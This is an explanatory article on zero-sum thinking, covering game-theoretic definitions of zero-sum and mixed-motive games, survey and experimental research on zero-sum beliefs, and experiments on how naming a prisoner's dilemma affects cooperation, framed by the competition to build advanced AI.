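# Zero-sum thinking and the competition to build advanced AI

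## Zero-sum, strictly competitive and general-sum games

Zero-sum thinking is the belief that one side's gain must be another side's loss. The belief is correct when two people divide $100, because every extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. It is not correct for two drivers who meet head-on in a single lane. They have a conflict, since each would like the other to give way, but if neither does, they crash, and both would have preferred almost any other outcome.

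People often describe the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), among companies and between the United States and China, as a race with one winner, in which whatever one side gains the other loses, as with the $100. Whether that description is right depends on what each competitor stands to gain or lose in each possible outcome. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has exact terms for these patterns of gain and loss.

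### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game in this sense consists of players, the actions open to each player, and each player's preferences over the possible outcomes. Payoffs are numbers that represent those preferences, with higher numbers for outcomes the player likes more.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in Osborne and Rubinstein's *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023), the police hold two suspects in a robbery but can prove only a lesser crime. If both keep quiet, each goes to jail for one year. If both admit to the robbery, each gets six years. If only one admits, that one goes free and the other gets seven years. Measured in free years out of the next seven, the payoffs are 6 each if both keep quiet and 1 each if both admit. If only one admits, that suspect gets 7 and the other gets 0.

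Admitting is a dominant strategy here, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other suspect does. A suspect who admits gets 7 instead of 6 if the other keeps quiet, and 1 instead of 0 if the other admits. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both to admit. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing their own action alone. This makes it stable, but it need not be a good outcome for anybody. Here both suspects would have been better off keeping quiet, with 6 each instead of 1.

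A cautious player might instead choose the maxmin action, the one whose worst possible result is best. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two sellers choose where to set up on a street. Customers live evenly along it and buy from the nearer seller. A seller in the exact middle gets at least half of the customers wherever the rival goes, and no other spot guarantees as much.

### When a game is strictly competitive

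In the sellers' game, the two shares of the customers always add up to one. A game whose payoffs add up to the same constant in every outcome is a constant-sum game, and if the constant is zero, it is a zero-sum game. The difference is cosmetic, because subtracting one half from each seller's share makes the game zero-sum without changing either seller's preferences. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Game Theory Week 1*, regard "constant-sum" as the more proper name for this reason, but "zero-sum" is the usual word for both.

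A strictly competitive game is a two-player game in which the players' preferences are exactly opposed. Because this definition refers to preferences rather than sums, it takes some work to show that it is equivalent to the definition of a zero-sum game. The difficulty is that players who rank outcomes in opposite orders may still agree about lotteries over those outcomes. Suppose that two neighbours dispute a strip of land. The whole strip is worth 10 to either of them and losing it is worth 0. Half a strip is too narrow to build on, so a split is worth only 4 to each. They rank these outcomes in opposite orders, with the split in the middle for both. But a coin toss for the whole strip is worth 5 to each on average, so they have a common interest in choosing it over the split. The economist Schelling (1960) pointed out in a footnote to *The Strategy of Conflict* that people who disagree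 completely about the ranking of outcomes may still have this sort of reason to cooperate.

Now suppose that the neighbours' preferences are also opposed over lotteries. The first neighbour is indifferent between the split, worth 4, and a lottery with a 40% chance of the whole strip. The second must also be indifferent, because if the second preferred one, the first would have to prefer the other. That lottery gives the second neighbour a 60% chance of the strip, so the split must be worth 6 to the second neighbour. The payoffs from the split now add up to 10, as they do in the other two outcomes. The same argument applies to any further outcome, so the game is constant-sum.

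The game theorist Robert Aumann stated the general result without proof in a 1987 survey. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou gave two proofs in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009), where they complained that textbooks repeated the assertion unproved while other writers treated strictly competitive games as a wider class. If table A lists the first player's payoffs and table B lists the second player's losses, then strict competition implies B = λA + μ for some positive number λ and some number μ. The second player's losses are therefore the first player's gains, measured in different units and from a different starting point. This result is stronger than the argument about the neighbours because it requires opposed preferences only over the lotteries that the two players can produce by randomising separately. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser extended it to a much wider range of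 games, including some with infinitely many actions, in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024). They also warn that opposed rankings of the outcomes alone, without lotteries, are not enough.

If both players rank some outcome below another, the game is not strictly competitive, and no choice of units will make it zero-sum. The drivers' game is not strictly competitive because both rank a crash below either of them giving way. The same is true of an AI race if some way of running it would end in a catastrophe for all the competitors. Only outcomes that the players' own choices can affect count. Two chess players would both prefer that the hall not burn down, but their game is still zero-sum as long as no move makes a fire more likely.

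Adding up the payoffs is a less reliable check because the units are arbitrary. If the second player's payoff is always minus twice the first player's, the total varies between outcomes, but halving the second player's payoffs makes every total zero. A game is general-sum if the total varies and no such rescaling makes it constant.

In a strictly competitive game, the rival's best reply is also the one that hurts a player most, so the player is right to assume the worst about the rival. *Zero Sum Games* (Rubinstein, 2005) proves that in any Nash equilibrium of such a game both players choose maxmin actions, and that all its equilibria give the same payoffs. Neither result is guaranteed in other games, where assuming the worst can make a player miss a good outcome that was available.

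### Five games and the order of their payoffs

Much of the writing on arms races and on AI uses a few games in which two players in identical positions each choose whether to cooperate or defect. By convention, each player gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker). The ranking of these four payoffs determines which game the players are in.

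| Game | Order of payoffs | Equilibria without randomising | Maxmin action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both defect | Defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Both cooperate, or both defect | Defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One defects, the other cooperates | Cooperate |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both defect | Defect |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P (or with T and S swapped) | Both cooperate | Cooperate |

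In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can hunt rabbits alone. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) explains why T is higher than P: a hunter who goes for rabbits while the other waits for the stag keeps all the rabbits. Neither hunter wants to exploit the other, and the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the other will do. Worst-case reasoning also does the most harm in this game. The maxmin action is to hunt rabbits, so two hunters who treat each other as adversaries will both go home with rabbits instead of sharing a stag.

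Chicken is the game of the two drivers, where "defect" means driving straight on. In deadlock, each player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, like two countries that would rather both be armed than both be disarmed, so neither would gain from an agreement to cooperate. Harmony poses no dilemma.

All five games are general-sum, including deadlock. When the players' positions are identical, both get R in one outcome and both get P in another, so they agree about which of the two is better unless R and P are equal. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (Mengesha, Sun and Roy, 2025) scores games of this type by how closely the two players' payoffs move together, and also finds none that is fully zero-sum.

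Games between players in different positions can be strictly competitive, but few of the small ones are. In 1966 Rapoport and Guyer classified the games with two players, two actions each and no ties. As *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) recounts, each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 games. Treating games as the same if they differ only in the labels on the actions leaves 144, and ignoring which player is which leaves 78. In only three of the 78 are the two rankings exact opposites. (This is a count of logical possibilities, so it is no guide to how often people find themselves in each one.)

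Players in a general-sum game may still fail to cooperate. In the suspects' game, the payoffs total 12 if both keep quiet, 7 if one admits and 2 if both admit. The game is far from constant-sum, yet the suspects get the lowest total when each follows their dominant strategy and admits. If a rivalry is general-sum, the rivals could do better or worse together, but whether they can reach the better outcome depends on which general-sum game they are in.

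A small change in payoffs can also turn one of these games into another. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) gives an example in which two countries dispute territory, and each can mobilise its army or refrain. If both mobilise, war is likely, and each gets 0. Say that a negotiated division is worth 2 to each, seizing the territory unopposed is worth 3, and losing it without a fight is worth 1, which makes the dispute a game of chicken. But if the humiliation of losing without a fight is worse than war, say −1, the dispute is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries mobilise.

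Even within chicken the loser's payoff matters. If the countries have no way of settling who will give way, there is an equilibrium in which each mobilises with some probability p, at which mobilising and refraining are equally good:

3(1 − p) = 2(1 − p) + 1p

This gives p = 1/2, so both mobilise a quarter of the time. If the loser's payoff rises from 1 to 1.5, p falls to 0.4 and the chance that both mobilise falls to 16%. The Academy concludes that improving the loser's payoff is as important for avoiding war as limiting the winner's gain.

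### Schelling's mixed-motive games

Schelling wrote *The Strategy of Conflict* during the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, when game theory had made most of its progress on zero-sum games. He thought these were the wrong place to start. Completely opposed interests, he wrote, would arise "in a war of complete extermination, otherwise not even in war." Short of that, both sides have reason to avoid some of the ways a conflict could go, and "winning" means doing well by one's own values, which is different from doing better than the adversary. (A player who values nothing except finishing ahead has different payoffs, and two such players really are in a zero-sum game.)

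Schelling called games that combine conflict with mutual dependence mixed-motive games. If every outcome is plotted as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis, the points in a game of pure conflict all lie on a line that slopes downward, and those in a game of pure common interest lie on a line that slopes upward. In a mixed-motive game, the line between at least one pair of points slopes downward and the line between at least one other pair slopes upward. Schelling's example is Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty on separate trains, each deciding whether to get off at the next station without knowing what the other will do. If Moriarty wins by getting off where Holmes does and Holmes wins by avoiding him, the game is zero-sum. If both win a prize for getting off at the same station, whichever it is, their interests coincide. If both need to meet but Holmes gains more at one station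 and Moriarty at the other, the game is mixed-motive, and they have the choice of station to bargain over.

Threats and promises play no role in the theory of zero-sum games, because a message that helped the sender would hurt the receiver, who could ignore it. They matter a great deal in mixed-motive games, where a player can even gain by giving up some of their own options. In Schelling's example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes a binding, public bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. The seller must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale. In a strictly competitive game, by contrast, forbidding a player one of their own actions can never lead to an equilibrium that is better for them, as Rubinstein has students show in an exercise.

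The idea was less obvious than it may look. In a preface to the 1980 edition, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defence minister who was writing a book on disarmament. Strachey told him how much Schelling's book had helped his thinking. Schelling assumed that one of its more sophisticated ideas had helped, but it was the simple idea that a conflict need not be zero-sum. Strachey had known that enemies can have common interests, but had thought of those interests as separable from the conflict.

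### Payoffs, beliefs and descriptions

Arguments about zero-sum competition often confuse three separate things: what the outcomes are worth to the players, what the players believe they are worth, and how people describe the situation. The Academy describes two generals who both think war undesirable. Each will prepare for peace as long as he expects the other to do so, and for war if he suspects otherwise. Their payoffs are those of a stag hunt. If one general wrongly believes that the other is bent on conquest, the payoffs don't change, but he will mobilise, and given his belief he will be right to. If a newspaper calls the standoff a struggle for supremacy, that description may or may not change what either general believes.

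A zero-sum belief is a belief about payoffs, and it can be true, as it is for the people dividing $100. It counts as zero-sum bias only when the situation is not zero-sum. Calling somebody biased therefore requires knowing the real payoffs, which can be hard to establish even in a classroom.

Osborne and Rubinstein report on a game in which two people each name a whole number of dollars from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named more then gives $5 to the other. Each player earns more by naming slightly less than the other, so if both care only about money, the only equilibrium is for both to name 180. Among 21,000 students of game theory, 22% named 180 and 43% named 300. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that many students cared about more than money and disliked gaining a few dollars at someone else's expense. But the most profitable choice against these students was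 298, so a student who cared only about money and predicted the others' choices well would also have named a high number. It is impossible to tell from the choices alone how much of the result came from what the students valued and how much from what they expected of each other.

Beliefs may also change the payoffs over time. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of border disputes. Two governments can treat territory as indivisible, so that one side's gain is the other's loss, or they can tie it to other issues and find trades that suit both. Governments that never look for such trades will not find any, so their experience will seem to confirm that none exist. Mengesha and colleagues support the general idea with a mathematical model and simulations of 200 artificial agents, so the mechanism is plausible but still needs evidence from real disputes.

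## Zero-sum beliefs: how they are measured and what causes them

In 1965 the anthropologist George Foster, who worked in rural Mexico, proposed that people in many peasant societies see wealth, status and most other good things as fixed in amount, so that one person can gain only at another's expense. He called this outlook the "image of limited good". The villagers he described may have had good reason to believe this. Land, livestock and authority are limited in a small village, as Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues note in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (2026), and groups often advance at one another's expense where markets are thin and technology hardly changes. But people may keep the belief after those conditions change, or apply it to situations where it is wrong.

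Negotiation researchers, including Max Bazerman in the 1980s and Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie in 1990, found a similar assumption in people trying to strike a deal. The fixed-pie bias is the assumption that the other side wants the opposite of what you want on every issue, when in fact it doesn't. Suppose an employer and a recruit have to agree on a salary and a starting date. Getting their way on salary is worth 30 points to the recruit and 10 to the employer, and for the date these values are reversed. On either issue alone, one side's gain is the other's loss. If they split both issues down the middle, each gets 20 points. If the recruit gets the salary and the employer gets the date, each gets 30. Negotiators who assume a fixed pie have no reason to look for this trade. According to research cited in *The politics of zero-sum thinking* (Davidai and Ongis, 2019), negotiators also tend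 to discredit favourable offers from the other side.

### What the surveys ask

A review of the field, *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs* by Davidai and Tepper (2023), distinguishes general zero-sum beliefs, which are about how life or society works as a whole, from domain-specific ones, which are about a single subject such as immigration or college grades. Researchers usually measure both by asking people how far they agree with statements like these:

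| Subject | Statement |
|---|---|
| Life in general | "Life is so devised that when somebody gains, others have to lose" |
| Wealth | "If someone gets richer, it means that somebody else gets poorer" |
| Gender | "As women gain social status, men lose social status" |
| National economies | "A stronger Chinese economy means a weaker US economy" |
| Territorial conflict | "Anything that happens that's good for Palestinians must be bad for Israelis" |

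The statements about life and wealth come from an eight-item scale, Belief in a Zero-Sum Game, which Joanna Różycka-Tran and colleagues published in 2015 and used in 37 countries. They treated the eight answers as signs of one belief. Andrews Fearon, Götz and colleagues (*Zero-sum mindset and its discontents*, 2021) gave the scale to 821 US residents, who agreed much more with the items about money than with the items about life in general (by 0.83 standard deviations). The answers fitted a model with two separate beliefs far better than a model with one, so someone who thinks that the rich get rich at the expense of the poor may not think that everything else works that way.

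To build a general measure of zero-sum thinking, Chinoy and colleagues surveyed about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023. They asked whether gains for one party generally come at the expense of others in four cases: ethnic groups, income classes, citizens and non-citizens, and countries that trade with each other. People who saw one of these as zero-sum tended to see the others that way too, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.57. Chinoy and colleagues combined the four answers into an index from 0 to 1, using the weighted average that captures the most variation in the answers. The index captures a little over half of that variation.

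The choice of survey questions can reverse a finding. Earlier studies that asked about race or gender found stronger zero-sum beliefs among White people than Black people, and among men than women. But on the broader index, Black respondents held the strongest zero-sum beliefs of any racial group.

International comparisons often rest on a single question in the World Values Survey, a long-running poll that has covered almost 100 countries. Respondents place themselves on a ten-point scale between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". When Chinoy and colleagues put this question to 8,801 of their own respondents, the answers had a correlation of only 0.18 with the index. They consider that high enough to use the question in place of the index in other countries. But a correlation of 0.18 means that the two measures share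 about 3% of their variation, so a result found with one may not hold for the other.

### Experiments with a right answer

None of the statements in the table is plainly false. Some people do get rich by making others poorer, and a respondent who agrees may be thinking of them. To show zero-sum bias, researchers therefore need a situation whose payoffs they know.

In 2010, Daniel Meegan found zero-sum thinking about university grades. His participants attended a university that graded work against a fixed standard, so everybody on a course could in principle get a high grade. Meegan showed them the grades that most of a class had already received for a presentation and asked them to predict the next one. After seeing many high grades, the students lowered their predictions, as if only a limited number of high grades were available. A run of high grades is, if anything, a reason to expect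 another, because it suggests an able class or a lenient teacher. Seeing many low grades did not make the students expect more high ones, so they were not simply assuming that grades must balance.

Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, measured zero-sum thinking by asking people to judge everyday exchanges. A voluntary sale normally benefits both parties, since otherwise the buyer would keep the money or the seller would keep the goods. In the first experiment, 86 people read about twelve exchanges, including the purchase of a $30 shirt, a $15 haircut and a swap of soy sauce for vinegar, and rated how each party had fared, from −5 (worse off than before) to 5 (better off). For 88% of participants, the two ratings added up to zero or less in at least one exchange.

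That percentage makes the error look more common than it was, because each participant had twelve chances to make it. On average, they rated 3.65 of the twelve exchanges this way, or about 30%, and more than half of those were swaps. In the eight sales for money, participants thought the buyer ended up worse off 32% of the time and the seller only 6% of the time. *Win–Win Denial*, a 2021 account of the research, gives the results for each sale. For example, when Sam pays Matt $33,000 for a Toyota, the average rating was 3.09 for Matt and −0.02 for Sam, and only 52% of participants thought both had gained.

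Johnson and colleagues suggest this happens because people confuse money with wealth, so whoever ends up with the cash seems to have won. In swaps, where no cash changes hands, the most common error was to say that a trader had neither gained nor lost. That answer denies mutual gain, but it doesn't express a belief that one side gains at the other's expense. Some participants may have taken "better off" to mean "richer", in which case they were right about the buyers. When a follow-up asked whether each party "benefited", the pattern was similar but the ratings were more positive overall, so the wording probably accounts for part of the effect.

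### Threat, scarcity and lack of deliberation

From studies like these, Davidai and Tepper identify three conditions under which zero-sum beliefs tend to arise, which can also occur together.

People are more prone to zero-sum beliefs when they feel threatened. People who expect a competitive negotiating partner see more conflict in the negotiation than those who expect a warm one. In experiments, the prospect of demographic change strengthened White Americans' belief that minorities gain at White people's expense. People are also more prone to zero-sum beliefs when they have a personal stake. Americans more readily believe that China gains at the expense of the United States than at the expense of countries in which they have no stake.

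Scarcity, real or imagined, has a similar effect. General zero-sum beliefs are stronger where national income is low or inflation is high. An example of imagined scarcity is the "lump of labour" fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work. If that were so, an immigrant could only get a job by taking it from somebody else. Comparing yourself with people who are better off can also make resources feel scarce. When experimenters prompted participants to compare themselves with the financially successful, the participants became more zero-sum about success.

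A well-known result about scarcity now looks doubtful. In 2017 Sirola and Pitesa reported that economic downturns lead people to see success as zero-sum, which makes them less willing to help their colleagues. Jingxuan, Changhao and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate this in *Economic Conditions Constitute Zero-Sum Beliefs as a Predictive and Classifiable Cognitive Structure* and found little evidence for the original findings. They also used statistical and machine-learning models to test how well zero-sum beliefs can be predicted, and still concluded that socioeconomic factors produce these beliefs. But predicting beliefs well does not establish what causes them. People in poor regions might hold stronger zero-sum beliefs because of poverty or something else about those regions. The failed replication weakens the evidence that economic changes alter people's beliefs, but it does not affect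 the other evidence on scarcity.

The remaining condition is a lack of deliberation. Conflicts of interest are often easier to see than mutual gains, which may be indirect or slow to arrive. Every sale involves a real conflict over the price, since each extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. People have to think further to notice that both would rather trade than not at a range of prices. In their second experiment, Johnson and colleagues gave participants a reason for each purchase, and the share who thought at least one exchange failed to produce a net gain fell from 88% to about 40%. An uninformative reason, that Sally bought the shirt because she wanted it, worked about as well as an informative one, that her favourite singer had worn one like it. Participants in the first experiment could have worked out that Sally wanted the shirt, but apparently many hadn't thought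 about it.

Davidai and Tepper also cite evidence that people trained in economics are much less likely to see trade and immigration as zero-sum. This is weaker support for the role of deliberation, because people choose whether to study economics, and those who do may already have differed from those who don't.

Some psychologists think that zero-sum beliefs evolved. Our nomadic ancestors could not accumulate much and had to compete for what there was, so those who guarded their share would have done better. Davidai and Tepper think this may help explain why people have such beliefs at all, but not why the same person sees one subject as zero-sum and another not, or why zero-sum beliefs about trade rise and fall over the years. They also point to the swaps in Johnson and colleagues' experiment. Barter is closer than buying with money to anything our ancestors did, so if people misjudged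 trades because their minds were adapted to older forms of exchange, they should have understood barter better than purchases, but they understood it less well.

The evidence from barter counts mainly against the version of the evolutionary account in which people evolved to understand like-for-like exchange and are confused by money. It has little bearing on whether people evolved to guard their share when a group divides up food, because that involves no exchange. Davidai and Tepper suggest that zero-sum belief may be an inherited default that reappears under threat or scarcity and that people can override by thinking.

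### Liberals, conservatives and policy

Before 2019, research had linked zero-sum belief mainly with conservatives. Davidai and Ongis suspected this depended on which subjects researchers had asked about. They predicted that conservatives would see challenges to the existing order as zero-sum, while liberals would see the existing order that way. They tested this in six studies with 3,223 participants, about two-thirds of whom came from a single wave of the World Values Survey. The table gives the correlation between conservatism and zero-sum belief in each study, except for study 1, where it gives a regression coefficient equivalent to a correlation of about −0.28. A positive number means that conservatives were more zero-sum than liberals.

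| Study | People analysed | Status quo upheld | Status quo challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,128 | Distribution of wealth: −0.32 | Not tested |
| 2 | 199 | Distribution of wealth: −0.27 | Race and gender relations: 0.61 |
| 3 | 200 | Policies for business: −0.44 | Policies for immigrants: 0.35 |
| 4 | 186 | Gains by the rich: −0.46 | Gains by immigrants: 0.27 |
| 5A | 296 | Advantages for White people: −0.33 | Advantages for Black people: 0.35 |
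| 5B | 197 | Employers' demands: −0.17 | Employees' demands: 0.44 |

The sign flips every time, although the −0.17 falls short of conventional statistical significance. Study 5A is the most informative because both groups of participants considered the same subject. One group read that the easier it is for Black students to get into college, the harder it is for White students. The other read the same sentence with Black and White swapped. Both statements are true if the number of places is fixed, and both may be false if colleges add places as they admit more students. Each participant read a randomly assigned version, so the two groups should not have differed in what they knew about college places. Yet their politics predicted opposite reactions to the two statements, which is hard to explain if everyone was only judging whether places are fixed.

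Davidai and Ongis conclude that people see conflict where it suits their side, but about 26% of liberals and 43% of conservatives did not fit the expected pattern. Davidai and Ongis acknowledge that the studies also could not separate people who believed what they said from people who adopted zero-sum language to persuade others. The same doubt applies to politicians who describe an issue as a struggle that only one side can win.

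Zero-sum belief also predicts opinions that party loyalty does not. In Chinoy and colleagues' survey, people with a higher index were more likely to favour redistribution from rich to poor, affirmative action for women and Black Americans, and tighter limits on immigration. This combination fits neither American party, but it makes sense if you believe that the rich have gained at the expense of the poor and that immigrants gain at the expense of citizens. Democrats scored higher on average, and yet the most zero-sum quarter of Democrats voted for Donald Trump in 2016 at a disproportionately high rate. (Davidai and Tepper's review has zero-sum beliefs about wealth going with *less* support for redistribution, but the results in both Chinoy and colleagues and Davidai and Ongis point the other way.)

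Some of these associations are inflated, because asking people whether the wealthy gain at others' expense is close to asking whether they favour redistribution. When Chinoy and colleagues left the most closely related question out of the index, the associations remained but fell by about half. Self-interest does not explain the remaining associations. Zero-sum belief was more strongly linked to support for redistribution among people with high incomes than among the poorest, and more strongly linked to support for gender equality among men than among women.

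### Family history, economic growth and age

Chinoy and colleagues also asked respondents about their parents and grandparents, to find out whether zero-sum thinking might pass down through families. They expected to find less of it in people whose families had prospered without visibly harming anyone, and more in people whose ancestors had been subjected to a relationship that really was zero-sum or worse, such as slavery.

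The results broadly agreed, though most of the differences were modest compared with the index's standard deviation of about 0.21. Respondents who had immigrated to the United States scored 0.044 lower than comparable people whose families had been there for generations. Respondents scored about 0.022 lower for each step their family had risen on a five-point scale of relative income since their great-grandparents' time. Black respondents who reported an enslaved ancestor scored 0.020 higher than other Black respondents.

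A person's beliefs today cannot have affected where their grandparents grew up, so studies of ancestry are less prone to reverse causation than most correlational studies. Some risk remains because respondents report their own family histories, and a person who thinks that others have always profited at their family's expense may remember that history differently. To guard against this, Chinoy and colleagues repeated the analysis of upward mobility using ancestors' occupations instead of their remembered incomes, and the association held.

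The findings on enslavement are harder to interpret. White respondents who reported an enslaved ancestor scored 0.144 higher than those who did not, seven times the difference among Black respondents. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that slavery and the racism that followed it affected all Black Americans, so those without enslaved ancestors are a poor comparison group. Also, 44% of Black respondents did not know whether they had an enslaved ancestor, and the main analysis counted them as having none. But the question also let respondents decide what enslavement meant, and some included indentured servitude and captivity in war. People with a zero-sum outlook may have been more willing to use the word.

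Families that rose in relative income are less zero-sum in their thinking, but Chinoy and colleagues found no clear sign that families that fell are more so. This asymmetry is puzzling if people learn from experience whether life is zero-sum, because a fall should then strengthen zero-sum beliefs. The researchers left the question for later work.

They then looked beyond the United States, using the World Values Survey to compare people from the same country whose childhoods fell in better or worse economic times. Those who grew up with faster growth were slightly less zero-sum. An extra three percentage points of growth a year throughout the first 20 years of life went with a score about 0.01 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Chinoy and colleagues think slower growth since 1970 may be why younger Americans are more zero-sum than older ones.

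Growing older may also have an effect of its own. *Zero-Sum Beliefs Across Age and Generations* (Vazquez-Olivieri, Kricheli-Katz and Keysar, 2025) compared younger and older adults in four experimental studies with 2,473 participants. In the first, 337 people aged 18 to 30 averaged 4.39 on the seven-point Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale, while 331 people aged 65 to 80 averaged 3.52. That gap is 0.88 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 between immigrants and people from long-settled families in Chinoy and colleagues' survey.

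Across their studies, Vazquez-Olivieri and colleagues attribute part of the age gap to older people's more positive thinking and part to their seeing resources as less scarce. The gap does not seem to come from older people having seen more cases in which everybody gained. When the researchers offered 25 cents for each good example of somebody getting rich without making others poorer, both age groups averaged about one good example per person. Mental decline is not a likely explanation either, since tests of attention and processing speed did not predict general zero-sum beliefs. Wealth seems to matter more, at least for the young. Young people worth $100,000 or more averaged 3.57, about the same as the old, whereas wealth made little difference among older participants.

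To separate ageing from generation, they used 207,171 responses to the World Values Survey from two periods two decades apart. They concluded that people become less zero-sum as they age and that today's older generation is also less zero-sum than today's young. Separating the two effects always requires an assumption, because a person's age is the survey year minus their birth year, so any change that affected everyone between the two surveys can look like an effect of ageing or of generation. If the difference between generations is real, it fits Chinoy and colleagues' explanation based on economic growth, but that explanation doesn't account for the effect of ageing.

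### When the belief is accurate

Being less zero-sum is an advantage only if it makes a person right more often. Older people might simply be slower to notice competition, even when it is real. Vazquez-Olivieri and colleagues tested this with 416 participants, who each read about one of two companies. One company rated employees against its expectations, so everyone could do well. The other ranked employees against each other, so one could rise only if another fell. Participants then rated how zero-sum the system was, from 1 to 7.

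| System | Younger participants | Older participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated against expectations | 4.50 | 3.71 |
| Ranked against each other | 5.89 | 5.68 |

Both age groups recognised the ranked system as more zero-sum. They differed clearly only on the rated system, where the younger group was less accurate. Older people may be better at telling the two systems apart, but the test for this was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The "right" answer for the rated system is also somewhat uncertain, because many real employers pay bonuses out of a fixed budget, and participants who had worked for one may have been drawing on that experience.

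Enron, the American energy company, used a similar ranked system. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes how Enron's chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, had employees ranked by relative performance, and those at the bottom lost their jobs however good their work was in absolute terms. An Enron employee who saw a colleague's success as a threat was correct. Zero-sum beliefs can also help people in less extreme workplaces. Davidai and Tepper cite a study of university graduates during rapid economic development, in which those who saw success at work as zero-sum adapted better to changes in their organisations.

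Whether a zero-sum belief is accurate also depends on which outcomes one counts. Andrews Fearon and colleagues observe that even a tennis match, which only one player can win, gives both players exercise. An election for a single seat is zero-sum between the candidates, but the policies that follow may benefit or harm almost everyone. A person can therefore be right that a contest is zero-sum and wrong about its wider effects. Survey items about "life" or "wealth" leave respondents to decide which outcomes to count.

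*The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* (Gavrilets and Seabright, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out when people would abandon false beliefs that put them at a disadvantage. Some people in the model lean towards believing that their environment is zero-sum and others towards believing that both sides can gain, and a belief spreads if those who hold it do better. When people meet at random, the more accurate belief replaces the less accurate one. Inaccurate beliefs can survive if people mostly deal with others who think as they do, or if they tend to conform. Leaders can benefit from gathering like-minded people into enclaves where the more biased belief prevails.

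## How the name given to a game changes cooperation

Experimenters have tested how much a game's description matters by having two people play a prisoner's dilemma for money and changing only the game's name. The payoffs stay the same, so any change in behaviour must come from the description.

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) reports the best-known experiments. Stanford undergraduates and Israeli fighter pilots played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, the Israelis in Hebrew. The game was called "the Wall Street Game" for half of each group and "the Community Game" for the other half, with the same rules and payoffs.

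According to a blog summary of the research, *Paper – The name of the game* (2012), first-round cooperation in both groups was higher in the Community Game by about 30 to 40 percentage points or more. Cooperation then fell under both names as players answered defection with defection, but it stayed higher in the Community Game.

The researchers had also asked the students' residential assistants and the pilots' flight instructors to predict who would cooperate. These predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors. The assistants and instructors also underestimated the effect of the name. When asked to consider both names, they changed their predictions by only 15 to 20 points, about half the real difference.

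Character may still matter even though reputation failed to predict cooperation. In *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, Bernold and colleagues (2023) measured character directly by having 188 participants in Zurich divide real money between themselves and a stranger. Generosity in this task correlated with later cooperation at 0.64 in a Community Game, 0.51 in a game with a neutral name, and only 0.21 in a Wall Street Game, which was too weak to distinguish from chance. Reputation may have failed because acquaintances are poor judges of how somebody will play an unfamiliar game, or because a competitive name makes character matter less.

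### Later experiments found smaller effects

Bernold and colleagues also collected earlier experiments on names. The table lists the ones for which they report a difference in cooperation, in percentage points. A positive number means more cooperation under the first name. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenters enlarge and divide equally among the members.

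| Year | Game | Names compared | Players | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Prisoner's dilemma | Community, Wall Street | 48 | +34.6 |
| 2004 | Public goods | Community, neutral | 40 | +20.7 |
| 2009 | Public goods | Community, Stock Exchange | 93 | −0.5 |
| 2012 | Prisoner's dilemma | Community, Wall Street | 448 | +18.5 |
| 2014 | Public goods | Teamwork, Paying Taxes | 528 | +8.7 |
| 2015 | Prisoner's dilemma | Community, Banker | 52 | −8.9 |
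| 2018 | Public goods | Tax Avoidance, neutral | 95 | −2.0 |
| 2020 | Prisoner's dilemma | Community, Stock Exchange | 204 | +10.7 |

The first row shows Liberman and colleagues' result. In the collection, only that difference and the one from 2012 are clearly significant. Two further experiments compared a suggestive name with a neutral one and found no significant effect.

The original experiment was too small to measure the effect precisely, and later ones suggest that it overstated the effect. The three later prisoner's dilemmas give an average difference of about 14 points, weighted by the number of players. This average is crude because the experiments had different designs, but it is a better guess than 35. In public goods games the effect is weaker still and may be zero.

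### What players want and what they expect

A name could affect cooperation by changing what players want or what they expect of each other. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player $3 and mutual defection pays each $1, while a lone defector gets $5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. For players who care only about money, this is a prisoner's dilemma. But if a player dislikes exploiting a cooperative partner as much as losing $3, doing so is worth only $2 to them, less than the $3 from mutual cooperation, so their payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

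If this player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p on average and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), so cooperating is better if p is above one half. The name "Wall Street" could make the player defect in two ways. It might remove the player's dislike of exploiting people, because exploiting people is fair play on Wall Street, or it might leave that dislike unchanged and lower p from 60% to 40%.

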